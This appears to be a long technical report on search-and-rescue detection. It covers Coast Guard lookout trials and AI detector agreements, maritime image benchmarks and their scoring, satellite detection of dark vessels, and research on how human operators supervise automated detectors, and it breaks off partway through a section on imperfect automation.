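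The project team reported that the birds found the target on the first pass about 90% of the time, and the aircrew 38% of the time. If the two had missed targets independently, a helicopter carrying both would have found about 94% of targets on the first pass.

The gap is impressive, but the comparison favoured the birds because they only had to look for the colours that the testers had put in the water, whereas the crew also had to fly the aircraft. The headline figures also leave out how often the birds pecked when there was no target. The trials provide little evidence of how well the birds would spot a person in dark clothes without a lifejacket, and a bird trained on colour would be of little use at night. The project ended in the early 1980s, and the Coast Guard never put the birds into service.

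A software detector can have the same weakness if most of the people in its training images wear bright lifejackets. Colour matters for human lookouts too, and Arsenault lists a current Coast Guard project on how visible the colours of approved lifesaving equipment are at sea.

### Wide-area cameras and the Australian trials

A steerable camera on an aircraft covers only a small patch of water at a time. ViDAR, from the Australian company Sentient Vision Systems, uses cameras that scan a wide arc and software that detects objects on the surface and sends the operator a small image of each one. The company has claimed that a small drone can cover up to 80 times as much sea in a flight with ViDAR as with a conventional camera.

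That figure comes from a vendor and measures how much water the camera films. Sweep width also depends on the share of objects in that water that the software and operator find. If the camera films a strip 80 times as wide but the software and operator find swimmers in it at a tenth of the rate, the sweep width is eight times as large. Rafts and boats are easier to see, so the gain for them could be much closer to 80. A planner would need independent measurements of detection rates for each type of object and sea state, and of false alarms per hour.

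The Royal Australian Navy took a cheaper approach with AI-Search, which adds detection software to ordinary cameras on existing aircraft. It developed the system with the Royal Australian Air Force and the Australian Maritime College. In 2020, the partners announced that they had tried it on a C-27J Spartan transport aircraft off Stradbroke Island, Queensland, and that it had detected targets at sea. The trial is good evidence that the equipment works on a Spartan, but the announcement did not include a detection rate or false-alarm rate that planners could use in a search plan.

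### The agreement with Zelim

The Coast Guard has mostly approached detection software through cooperative research and development agreements. Under these, a federal agency and a company share staff, equipment and data, but the agency pays the company nothing. Signing one doesn't mean the Coast Guard has judged the product to be good.

According to ExecutiveBiz's *Coast Guard Soliciting Comments on AI-Powered Detection Tech Development* (2022), the Coast Guard was considering Zelim, a maker of uncrewed rescue boats, as a partner to test a casualty detection system called SARBox. The Coast Guard and Zelim signed an agreement in 2023. By then the company, an Edinburgh start-up, was calling its detection software ZOE.

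According to Ocean News' *Zelim Teams Up with US Coast Guard to Trial AI in Search*, the partners wanted an objective way to measure AI detection against accepted standards. They planned to use unclassified optical sensors in a range of conditions. So in 2023 the Coast Guard had been measuring lookouts for 45 years but was still looking for a way to compare them with a detector.

Zelim says that ZOE can detect and track several people or boats at once "by day or night, storm, or fog", and that it gives the operator visual and audible alerts. The company also argues that human searchers are inconsistent because of glare, fatigue and differences in eyesight. This is reasonable, since software doesn't get tired, but glare also affects cameras, and software can't detect a swimmer whom fog hides from the sensor. The claim about fog needs to be tested with a specified camera in measured visibility.

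Sea Technology's *Zelim to Develop AI for USCG SAR* repeats the claim in nearly identical words, including the comparison of a swimmer's visible head to a football, so the two trade magazines count as one source, the company. Both articles announced the agreement before its trials, so neither gives a detection rate.

### Who runs the test

In June 2024, the U.S. Coast Guard (2024) proposed another agreement, with the drone maker AeroVironment, to evaluate equipment for uncrewed craft and the automated analysis of overhead images. A year later it proposed one with Teledyne FLIR, which makes infrared cameras, to test neural networks that classify what appears on cameras aboard Coast Guard vessels or aircraft.

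The division of labour in the second proposal affects how far an outsider should trust the results. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2025), the Coast Guard would write the test plans, provide the test range and produce the final report. The company would supply the cameras and operators, and collect and analyse the data. This is better than a company designing the test of its own product, because the Coast Guard decides what to measure. But the company's operators probably know the system far better than an ordinary crew would, and its analysts decide how to handle ambiguous cases, such as a box that appears on a target for a single frame.

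The partners also plan to alternate between collecting data, analysing it and changing the software. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but after several rounds the developers will have adjusted the software to the waters, targets and weather of the trials, so it will probably score higher there than elsewhere. A fair final test would be held in a new place, with no further changes to the software.

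Some exercises at sea are not designed to measure detection. FlightGlobal's *US Coast Guard trials uncrewed aircraft for search and rescue* describes one in the Caribbean in which a Puma, a small ship-launched drone, and an uncrewed vessel searched together for ships and people in the water by day and night. Such an exercise can show whether the two craft can share a search. To calculate a sweep width, the testers would also have to log every target the craft passed without detecting.

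### The Coast Guard's timetable to 2030

The Research and Development Center's current project on sensor performance, which began in April 2024, aims to find a quick and affordable way to put sensors into SAROPS. Measuring every camera against every object in every sea state would take too many passes, so the researchers want to know whether they can calculate the curves instead. They will measure curves for one type of sensor and compare them with calculated ones.

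In June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard Research and Development Center asked boat owners whether they could support its search and rescue field experiments. The center's *Marine Vessel Support Services for Search and Rescue (SAR) Field Exercises* describes three experiments planned between September 2026 and October 2027, with daylight and infrared cameras on Coast Guard aircraft and vessels. They would take place in Block Island Sound, where the series began in 1978; in the waters near Oregon Inlet, North Carolina; and along the Florida coast from Clearwater to the Keys. The targets would be manikins and six-person life rafts, which contractors would moor at set coordinates, and fishing boats 25 to 35 feet long.

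Three regions should give a better range of water and weather than one, but trials of this kind still have to leave some conditions out. The hired boats must be able to work under a small craft advisory, which is the milder end of bad weather, and no responsible tester would send them out in the storms that sink ships. A moored manikin does not wave, slip under or drift away from its raft. Unless the testers heat it, it will also look different from a living person in infrared images.

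Crews in a trial also know that it is under way and that there are targets in the water, so they have good reason to stay alert. On a real search, a crew may look at empty sea for days. Testers could get closer to these conditions by including long runs with no targets and by testing crews at the end of a normal duty period. Runs with no targets would also be the best way to count false alarms, since any target reported during them is a mistake. They are expensive, though, because they use trial time without adding data to the lateral range curve.

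As of January 2026, Arsenault gave these dates for the remaining main results:

- November 2027: whether calculated curves match measured ones for the chosen sensor;
- December 2028: how best to use that sensor in a search;
- June 2029: lateral range curves for use in SAROPS;
- August 2030: whether calculated curves match measured ones for sensors with AI detection.

The AI detector comes last and may well be the hardest part to predict. Given the camera, the distance and the haze, physics can predict fairly well how many pixels a raft will fill and how strongly it will stand out from the water, but not what a neural network will do with those pixels, because that depends on its training images. Two detectors connected to the same camera can have different detection curves, and a software update can change a detector's curve.

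A curve measured for one detector in 2030 might therefore be out of date soon afterwards. A general method for calculating curves, which is also among the project's objectives, would be more useful. If it works, the Coast Guard could recalculate a curve after each update and confirm it with a small trial, rather than run a new set of passes at sea for every major update.

Until then, a planner whose aircraft carries a detector has to choose a sweep width without a validated curve. The cautious choice is to use the sweep width for the same camera without AI, which assumes the detector adds nothing. Even that could be too high if the operator looks only at the detector's marks instead of the full picture.

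### The LOOKOUT proposal

On October 26, 2026, the Coast Guard announced that it planned another agreement, with LOOKOUT, a company that makes an AI vision system for boats. The system detects objects in video from a boat or another platform. Defense Daily points out that the notice refers to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's term for it.

ExecutiveGov reports that the evaluation will focus on establishing a reliable coverage factor to support data-based lateral range curves. This goal is more specific than the one in the Zelim agreement, and it is the right kind of goal because search planners could use the resulting measure of a detector's performance.

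The wording is odd, however, because a detector has no fixed coverage factor. The same detector could reach 0.2 on a short flight and 2 on a long one over the same area. The testers will need to measure the curve for each kind of object first, and leave the coverage factor to the planner.

The Coast Guard wants a portable, self-contained product that is already on the market, does its computing on board and works with video from any compatible camera. Working with any compatible camera would make the system easier to install across a mixed fleet, but it multiplies the testing because each combination of camera, mounting height and detector needs its own detection curve. A detector that finds 80% of swimmers through a stabilised aircraft camera might find far fewer through a cheap one on a small boat, where spray covers the lens and waves tilt the horizon.

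Under the proposal, the Coast Guard would supply technical staff and video feeds, the company would help install the system, and the two would work together on a summary report. The Coast Guard asked for comments by November 25 and said it would also consider other companies. If the tests go ahead and the partners publish the misses and false alarms along with the detections, planners could have measured figures for at least one detector well before August 2030.

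## Image benchmarks: what detection software scores and where it fails

Trials at sea are slow and expensive, so most published figures for detectors come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images that researchers can use to compare detectors at almost no cost. But benchmark scores differ from the measures search planners use, and most of the images were taken on days when it was safe to put volunteers in the water.

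### How a benchmark scores a detector

A scoring program first checks whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called the intersection over union, is 1 when the boxes coincide exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. Many benchmarks count the predicted box as a match when the ratio is at least 0.5.

That rule penalizes position errors more heavily for small objects. Suppose the true box around a swimmer is 8 by 8 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low. The boxes share 36 of the 92 pixels they cover together, a ratio of 0.39, so the swimmer counts as missed and the predicted box counts as a false alarm, even though an operator who checked the box would be looking at the swimmer. The same error on an 80-by-80-pixel box around a boat gives a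 ratio of 0.91.

Average precision (AP) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The program ranks the detector's marks by confidence score, works down the list and calculates precision and recall after each mark. AP is the area under the curve of precision *P* against recall *r*:

AP = ∫₀¹ *P*(*r*) d*r*

Suppose there are four swimmers, and the detector's highest-scoring marks are, in order, two swimmers, a whitecap and a third swimmer. It never finds the fourth swimmer. Precision is 100% at the first two finds and 75% at the third, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 69%. A thousand more false alarms with lower scores would leave AP at 69%, but if the operator's threshold were low enough to show them, the operator would have to check them all.

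AP50 counts a match when the overlap is at least 0.5. The stricter version, usually called AP, averages the results for ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The two scores can differ widely for people at sea. One detector that Ning and Vandewalle tested scored 37.4% on AP50 and 15.6% on AP, though neither figure is the share of people it found.

Most benchmarks then take the mean over all classes, so a detector can have a respectable score and still be poor at finding people. For example, a detector that scores 95% on boats, 90% on buoys, 85% on jet skis and 30% on swimmers has a mean of 75%.

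### SeaDronesSee and its first results

The best-known benchmark for detecting people in the water is *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Tübingen in Germany. Boats took more than 20 volunteers into open water on several days, and drones filmed them from heights of 5 to 260 metres, at camera angles from horizontal to straight down.

The team labelled six classes: swimmers, swimmers in lifejackets, people on boats without lifejackets, people on boats in lifejackets, boats, and empty lifejackets. The detection set has 5,630 images, including 1,796 for testing. The team withheld the test labels, so other researchers must upload their predictions to a server for scoring.

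These are AP50 scores, in percent, for five of the six detectors that the team tested. The mean covers all six classes.

| Detector | Mean | Swimmer | Swimmer in lifejacket | Boat | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 54.7 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 96.7 | 2 |
| CenterNet, Hourglass-104 | 50.3 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 95.8 | 6 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 95.5 | 26 |
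| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.1 | 24.6 | 54.1 | 89.2 | 14 |
| CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 81.9 | 78 |

All five detectors did well on boats, but their scores for swimmers ranged from 21% to 78%. The mean understates how well the best detector finds swimmers, because that detector scored under 1% on empty lifejackets. It slightly overstates how well the ResNet-50 version finds them.

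The way the team divided the images probably raised all the scores. They cut each video into three parts, for training, validation and testing, so the test images show the same volunteers in the same water and light as the training images. The scores are fair for comparing detectors, but they probably overstate how well a detector would work in waters that were not in its training images.

### The workshop challenges up to 2026

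The benchmark became part of a yearly competition, the Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision. The first edition, described in *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022), had two contests for drones, one in detecting objects at sea and one in tracking them, and two in finding obstacles from surface vessels.

Later editions moved to other tasks. The drone contest in *2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision MaCVi 2024* (2024) covered tracking objects and recognising them when they reappear, and *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) covered surface vessels and underwater vision. None of the five contests in the latest edition (2026) scored the detection of swimmers from the air, the task that matters most to a rescue drone. Researchers can still submit results to the SeaDronesSee leaderboard, now through the workshop's site.

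Small objects were still hard to detect in the 2026 contests. According to *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, the winner of the thermal-camera contest reached an AP of 48.7% and an AP50 of 82.7%, compared with 31.4% and 63.1% for the organisers' baseline. About 63% of the objects in those images were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

The winning team combined six detectors, which together needed two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. The team also trained them on the test images, using the detectors' own predictions as labels, which a crew arriving over new water could not do in advance. The third-placed team gained 2.7 percentage points by correcting inconsistent labels for wind turbines, more than the 1.8 points that separated it from first place. Small differences on a leaderboard may therefore reflect the quality of the labels more than that of the detectors.

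Another 2026 contest used pictures taken from surface vessels. Its winner scored 53.5%, averaged over 11 classes, on a measure that combines finding objects with tracing their outlines. It averaged 95.8% for water, sky and fixed obstacles, but 37.7% for eight kinds of moving obstacle, including boats, buoys and swimmers. The smallest obstacles were the most common and had the lowest detection rates.

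### What makes people hard to detect

A person covers fewer pixels when the camera films a wider strip. If a camera with 3,840 pixels across films a strip 100 metres wide, a head and shoulders half a metre across is about 19 pixels wide. If the strip is 400 metres wide, the head and shoulders are about 5 pixels wide. The wider strip gives a larger sweep width only if recall falls by less than a factor of four. *MITE-Net* (2026) uses a subset of SeaDronesSee selected for tiny targets, most of which cover no more than 256 pixels (16 by 16).

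In the 2021 results, all six detectors scored highest on images from the top height band, above 208 metres. The best detector's AP50 was 78.3% in that band and 56.8% for images taken below about 56 metres. Varga and colleagues note that the high images were mostly taken looking straight down, whereas the low ones were taken from every angle. They also used several cameras of different resolution. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of height with that of angle and probably camera, so it does not give planners a reason to fly higher. A fair test would fly the same camera at the same angle over the same swimmers at several heights.

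Clothing also affects scores, and bright colours help most detectors but not all. The ResNet-50 detector scored 54.1% on swimmers in lifejackets and 24.6% on those without. The gap was much smaller for the best detector, and EfficientDet-D0 did better on swimmers without lifejackets.

Glare and whitecaps cause false alarms because they are small, bright and different from the water around them. *Fast Region of Interest Proposals on Maritime UAVs* (Kiefer and Zell, 2023) addresses this with software that learns what open sea looks like from footage of empty water. The software predicts the next video frame from the last four and marks where the real frame differs most from the prediction. Because it trains on empty water, it needs no labelled people and can detect wreckage that isn't on a list of classes.

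One study measured the share of objects found when the drone could transmit only 5% of each picture. On SeaDronesSee video, removing small isolated differences, such as sun glitter, raised this share from 66.2% to 68.6%. Averaging over successive frames, which suppresses short-lived waves, raised it to 70.1%. A standard method for separating moving objects from a background found only 0.2%, presumably because the background at sea also moves.

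The sky was a bigger problem than the sun's reflections. In the 5% of frames that showed the horizon, the software found 47.0% of objects. That rose to 86.3% when the researchers used the drone's height and camera angle to cut out everything above the horizon. These figures combine people, boats and other objects, so the share of swimmers found could be quite different.

Waves also hide people, and benchmark scores may not reflect this. Labellers draw boxes only around people they can see, so failing to detect a swimmer covered by a wave doesn't count as a miss. If a detector finds a swimmer's head in 60% of the frames where it is visible, and the head is above water half the time, the detector finds the swimmer in only 30% of all frames.

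For the 2026 workshop, three teams trained software to label each pixel as water, sky, fixed obstacle or moving obstacle, using daylight cameras, thermal cameras and laser ranging together. The overlap between predicted and true moving obstacles fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% at night for the winner, and from 70.3% to 7.4% for the runner-up. A thermal camera isn't enough if the software has not learned to rely on it when the daylight camera's image is dark.

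Unfamiliar recordings can lower scores just as much. On one of the five recordings that Ning and Vandewalle held out for testing, all three detectors had an average precision (AP) close to zero. A planner who saw only the average over the five would not know that the software could find almost nobody on a flight.

### Simulated weather and event cameras

Researchers rarely film volunteers in bad weather, so some simulate it. For *Enhancing Robustness of Human Detection Algorithms in Maritime SAR* (2024), Tjia, Wijaya and colleagues merged two public sets of drone images, 13,282 in total, all taken in clear daylight. They then added copies altered to imitate fog (a white layer), rain (a rain texture), strong sun (extra brightness and a yellow tint) and night (a darker, bluer image).

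One detector found 87% of people when it trained on the original pictures and 91% when it also trained on the altered ones. A second detector improved from 89% to 91%, but the 89% figure comes from another team's study, so that comparison is weaker.

The gain is plausible, but the results are not broken down by type of weather, so it is hard to tell how well detection works in any one type. Half the pictures were clear, so a recall of 91% could mean 99% in clear daylight and 83% across all the simulated weather. The researchers put each altered picture in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but a detector could still train on a photograph and be tested on its foggy copy. The simulation can put a white layer over a photograph of calm water, but it does not add the steep waves, foam and spray of a real storm.

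Ning and Vandewalle studied the blur that occurs when a moving drone films in low light. An ordinary camera then needs a longer exposure, and the drone's movement smears a small head across the picture. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal whenever its own brightness changes by a set amount, so there is no shared exposure to blur. The researchers didn't have an event camera over the sea, so they simulated its signals from drone videos of rescue scenes. They simulated long exposures by blending successive frames of the same videos.

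On the original video, the event-based detector and the better of two ordinary detectors both had an AP of 15.6% for people. With simulated exposures of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds, the ordinary detector's AP fell to 14.3%, 9.4% and 4.8%. The event-based detector's AP stayed at 15.6% only because the researchers reused its results from the original sharp video.

This is better evidence of how much blur hurts an ordinary detector than of how well an event camera would work at night. A dark sea is both dim and blurry, but the study tested those conditions separately. When the researchers cut the brightness to a quarter, the event-based detector's recall fell from 37.3% to 30.2%, while the better ordinary detector's fell only from 38.0% to 36.4%. They also switched off most of the simulated sensor noise, though a real event camera would have such noise in the dark. The "person" class included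 people on boats and boards, so even these modest scores are not for people in the water alone.

### Accuracy and speed on a drone's own computer

A detector on a small drone shares a battery with the motors. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer suitable for drones, Ning and Vandewalle's event-based detector needed about 136 milliseconds and 2.02 joules per sample. The better ordinary detector needed 59 milliseconds and 0.77 joules, and the smaller one needed 21 milliseconds and 0.23 joules. These times exclude the time spent preparing the camera's data.

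Large images are harder to process quickly. Kiefer and Zell's software processed 27 frames a second at 4K resolution on a drone's computer, while two methods that were more elaborate processed 1 and 3. Designers often shrink the images instead. The 2026 workshop's contest for small onboard computers required at least 30 frames a second on images 768 pixels wide. Shrinking a 4K frame to that width would reduce a 20-pixel swimmer to 4 pixels. The winner ran at 66.5 frames a second, with a recall of 69.7% and a precision of 62.6% for moving obstacles, but did not beat the previous year's winner on the main score.

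A higher frame rate may not justify that loss of detail. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its camera covers 60 metres along the track, a swimmer stays in view for three seconds. At 27 frames per second, the detector processes 81 nearly identical frames in that time. At 2 frames per second, it processes 6. The most accurate detector in the 2021 table ran at 2 frames per second and had an AP50 of 78% on swimmers, while the fastest ran at 78 frames per second and had an AP50 of 21%. Those speeds come from a desktop graphics card, so the accurate detector would be slower on a drone, but processing even one or two frames per pass accurately could be more useful than processing 200 poorly.

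Another option is to send parts of each frame to a larger computer. Kiefer and Zell's software divides the frame into 1,296 squares and picks the 65 with the largest prediction errors. It always picks 65, even when the sea is empty, so it is suitable only as a first stage. Merging neighbouring squares cuts the number of regions to about 6, but recall drops from 70.1% to 64.3%.

### Finding dark vessels in satellite radar images

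Drones can't cover a whole ocean, so agencies also use radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Metal hulls reflect radar strongly and appear as bright spots on darker water. Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Analysts call a vessel "dark" if it appears in the radar image but has no matching broadcast.

To find dark vessels, software marks the bright spots in the radar image, estimates where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed, and matches spots to ships. It treats the unmatched spots as possible dark vessels. Each step can introduce errors. A rock or a wind turbine can look like a ship, a gap in radio reception can make a law-abiding ship look dark, and radar shows a moving ship slightly away from its true position, which can prevent a correct match.

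The main public benchmark is xView3, which the US Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps activity at sea, released for a competition in 2021. It has nearly 1,000 radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites and more than 240,000 labelled objects. Its overall score combines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = *D* × (1 + *S* + *V* + *F* + *L*) / 5

*D* measures detection everywhere, *S* detection within 2 kilometres of shore, *V* telling vessels from other objects, *F* telling fishing vessels from other vessels, and *L* the accuracy of the estimated length. Entrants did much worse near shore, where piers, rocks and crowded anchorages confuse both software and human labellers. The overall score partly hides this. An entrant with 0.8 on every measure scores 0.67 overall, and would still score 0.59 if its *S* dropped to 0.3.

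The labels are uncertain because nobody checked them at sea. Some came from matches with AIS broadcasts and others from analysts who examined the radar images, and each has a high, medium or low confidence rating. The scoring leaves out low-confidence objects, which include some of the hardest cases. Whether a ship was fishing is known mainly for ships that broadcast AIS, but the software is meant to find ships that don't.

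In 2024, Global Fishing Watch researchers applied similar methods to satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and estimated that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking. If so, a vessel's absence from tracking is weak evidence of smuggling, especially since many small boats have no legal duty to broadcast. Smugglers' boats may also be missing from the images. A pixel covers about 10 metres, and a go-fast boat may be little longer than that, with a fibreglass hull that reflects radar poorly.

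### From a benchmark score to a search plan

To calculate a sweep width, a planner needs to know the chance of detecting a person at least once per pass, at each sideways distance. AP scores boxes in separate frames, so it doesn't measure detection per pass or show how detection changes with distance. SeaDronesSee records the drone's position, height and camera angle for every frame. Researchers could use these to estimate how far each swimmer was from the drone's track and draw a rough lateral range curve, though only for fair weather and for drones that flew where the swimmers were.

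The benchmark's tracking videos also help show how far repeated frames count as separate chances to find someone, a question from search theory. One tracker in the 2021 paper found swimmers in 30.1% of their appearances. It lost 37 swimmers for more than 80% of their time in view and followed 6 for at least 80% of theirs. If the frames were independent, it would have found nearly every swimmer about 30% of the time. Misses therefore cluster on particular people, and more frames won't help find someone the software can't detect. A better tracker, with 85.5% recall, still lost 4 swimmers for most of their time in view.

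Measuring false alarms per flight hour requires footage of long stretches of ordinary sea. Ning and Vandewalle's precision and recall figures imply that, with the 100-millisecond exposure, the better ordinary detector raised about 550 false alarms on 843 test images, or 0.66 per image. At one image a second, that would be about 2,400 an hour. But over empty water, without the boats and boards of a staged rescue, nearly half of those alarms might disappear, or their number might double.

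Kiefer and Zell have published more than an hour of drone video with no people, boats or buoys in it. Running a detector on that video would give a direct count of false alarms, but a detector that raised none in 60 minutes could still have a true rate of up to about 3 an hour, at 95% confidence. It would take several days of flying in different seas to learn much about false alarms in rough weather.

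Time to first detection depends on the whole search. Under the random-search formula, an aircraft flying at speed *v* with sweep width *W* takes an average of *A* / (*Wv*) to find a person in an area *A*. For the earlier aircraft, searching 100 square nautical miles at 90 knots, that is 5.6 hours with a sweep width of 0.2 nautical miles and 2.8 hours with 0.4. Benchmarks can't measure this time because their videos usually start with the swimmer already in view. Testers would have to record complete flights over hidden targets, from arrival in the area until the operator confirms a person, including time spent on false alarms.

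## Experiments on people who supervise automatic detection

The sweep width of a supervised detector depends on how well the person and the software work together, which neither lookout trials nor software benchmarks measure. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people watching for rare signals, and more recently they have studied people who get help from software. Few have worked with rescue crews, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on students at screens and studies of mammogram and airport baggage screening.

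In bad conditions, missed people are a bigger problem than false alarms. An operator can reject a false alarm by looking at the box the detector drew, but has to find a missed person without one. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated low light, recall fell to zero for all three detectors. In conditions where the detectors still produced boxes, most of the boxes were on a person. An operator who assumes the water is empty because there are no boxes shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking.

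### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The operators were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, they missed more of the blips on their screens as the watch went on.

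Mackworth built a test that was just as dull. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step per second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. Shalev reports in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, about one in every 100 steps. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

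Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later studies with other tasks found that at least half of the final loss usually came in the first 15 minutes. The drop after only half an hour is about as large as the correction that rescue planners make for an excessively tired crew.

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, participants watched for two hours while expecting a telephone message. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when someone called after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that urging people to be attentive had no effect, whereas feedback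 on their performance helped. Mackworth also told one group to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display was in a "danger zone", but this made no difference.

### Missing the signal or hesitating to report it

An operator can report fewer targets because they have become harder to tell apart from the background, or because the operator now wants more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing the hit rate *H* (the share of targets reported) with the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of other objects reported as targets):

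*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *d*′ is the operator's sensitivity, and *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an operator starts a watch by reporting 84% of swimmers and 16% of whitecaps. The *z* values are 1 and −1, so *d*′ is 2. An hour later, the operator reports 50% of swimmers and 2.3% of whitecaps. The *z* values are now 0 and −2, so *d*′ is still 2. The operator can distinguish swimmers from whitecaps as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting. If false alarms had stayed at 16% while hits fell to 50%, *d*′ would have dropped to 1.

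Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether greater caution or lost sensitivity causes the decrement. In experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory, people became more cautious but no less sensitive. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in people watching for brief pauses in a clock hand's movement. Some early researchers attributed the difference to the pace of events, with greater caution dominating in slow tasks and lost sensitivity playing a larger part in fast ones. Klein and Feltmate point out that people may also stop looking for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations in the data.

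The remedy depends on the cause. Telling a cautious operator that false reports have minor consequences might help, but it would do little for one who is daydreaming.

Automation can make watching duller because the operator monitors equipment instead of controlling it. Wohleber (2019) cites an experiment on simulated drone missions in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a task of just over 32 minutes, while a search flight can last for hours.

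### When targets are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started searching. In the best-known demonstration, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and cancers.

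People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. They give up sooner and look at fewer of the objects in each image, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. They also become less willing to say they have found something. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that wandering attention was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

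The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices. The task was fairly easy, which may explain the result and makes it less reassuring for harder searches, such as looking for a person's dark head among whitecaps.

In most of these experiments, the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that this differs from vigilance tasks. Live video from an aircraft keeps moving, and in the earlier drone example, a swimmer was in view for three seconds. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds, so slowing the aircraft a little could help the operator as well as the software.

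A detector can reduce the rarity problem for the objects it marks. In the earlier example with one real vessel per 1,000 events, nearly 5% of the marks were real, so an operator who checked only the marks would see targets almost 50 times as often as one who checked every event. But targets are still rare at 5%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss more than 40% of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below.

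*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the task of confirming a detector's marks. Researchers had already found that the low-prevalence effect disappeared if people only had to pick the item that looked most like the target. Gillies and Kosovicheva then had people also decide whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect returned at this second step. In a supervised search, the detector picks the item and the operator makes the yes-or-no decision, so the operator could still reject a box that contains a real swimmer.

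### What wrong marks do to a search

Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, compared people searching with and without a detector of the same general type as some in the SeaDronesSee results. They had 120 observers look for people carrying weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene contained 20 people, zero to three of them armed. The observers each did two 20-minute sessions, with the detector's help in one, both or neither. The detector drew a red box around anyone it classified as armed and a blue box around anyone it classified as unarmed.

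The detector's boxes reduced false alarms among both stronger and weaker observers, but did not significantly reduce the number of targets missed because people never looked at them. Even with the boxes, only the stronger observers, whose hit rate without help was above the detector's, did better than the detector.

This task was easier than supervising a detector during a search at sea. More than 60% of the scenes contained a target, and when the detector failed to recognise an armed person, it still drew a blue box around them, so the observer knew where to check. When a detector misses a swimmer, it draws no box to show the observer where to look.

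Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, studied what happens when the cues are wrong. Participants did a drone surveillance task in virtual reality with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. In the hardest condition the scene was dark. The researchers then combined individual answers to simulate majority votes by teams of different sizes.

| Cue from the AI, in the dark condition | Two-person team | Eight-person team |
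|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Wrong | 46.5% | 42.6% |
| All trials together | 84.5% | 89.4% |

These figures imply that roughly one cue in six was wrong. When the cue was wrong, individuals averaged 43.5% correct, which is worse than chance. Adding people made the vote less accurate in these cases because they had all seen the same cue and tended to make the same mistake. Judged by the overall score alone, a larger team would have seemed safer.

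When the cue was wrong, even the answers that people gave with very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time. Giving more weight to confident team members raised the accuracy of an eight-person team from 42.6% to 54.4%. Using recorded brain activity to weight the votes raised it to 68.3%, but the researchers did this weighting in a later simulation, not while people were making decisions.

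A wrong computer mark may do harm even when the operator correctly rejects it. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses evidence that a conspicuous distraction can make people end their search too soon, and examines whether wrong computer marks have the same effect. If they do, a box on a whitecap could cause the operator to miss a swimmer elsewhere in the frame.

### Crying wolf

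People comply with a detection system when they act on its alerts, and rely on it when they take no precautions while it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) describes the usual expectation that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to complete the mission, watch the ground for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems for faults. One group had no automatic help with the monitoring, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, one tending to raise false alerts and the other tending to miss faults.

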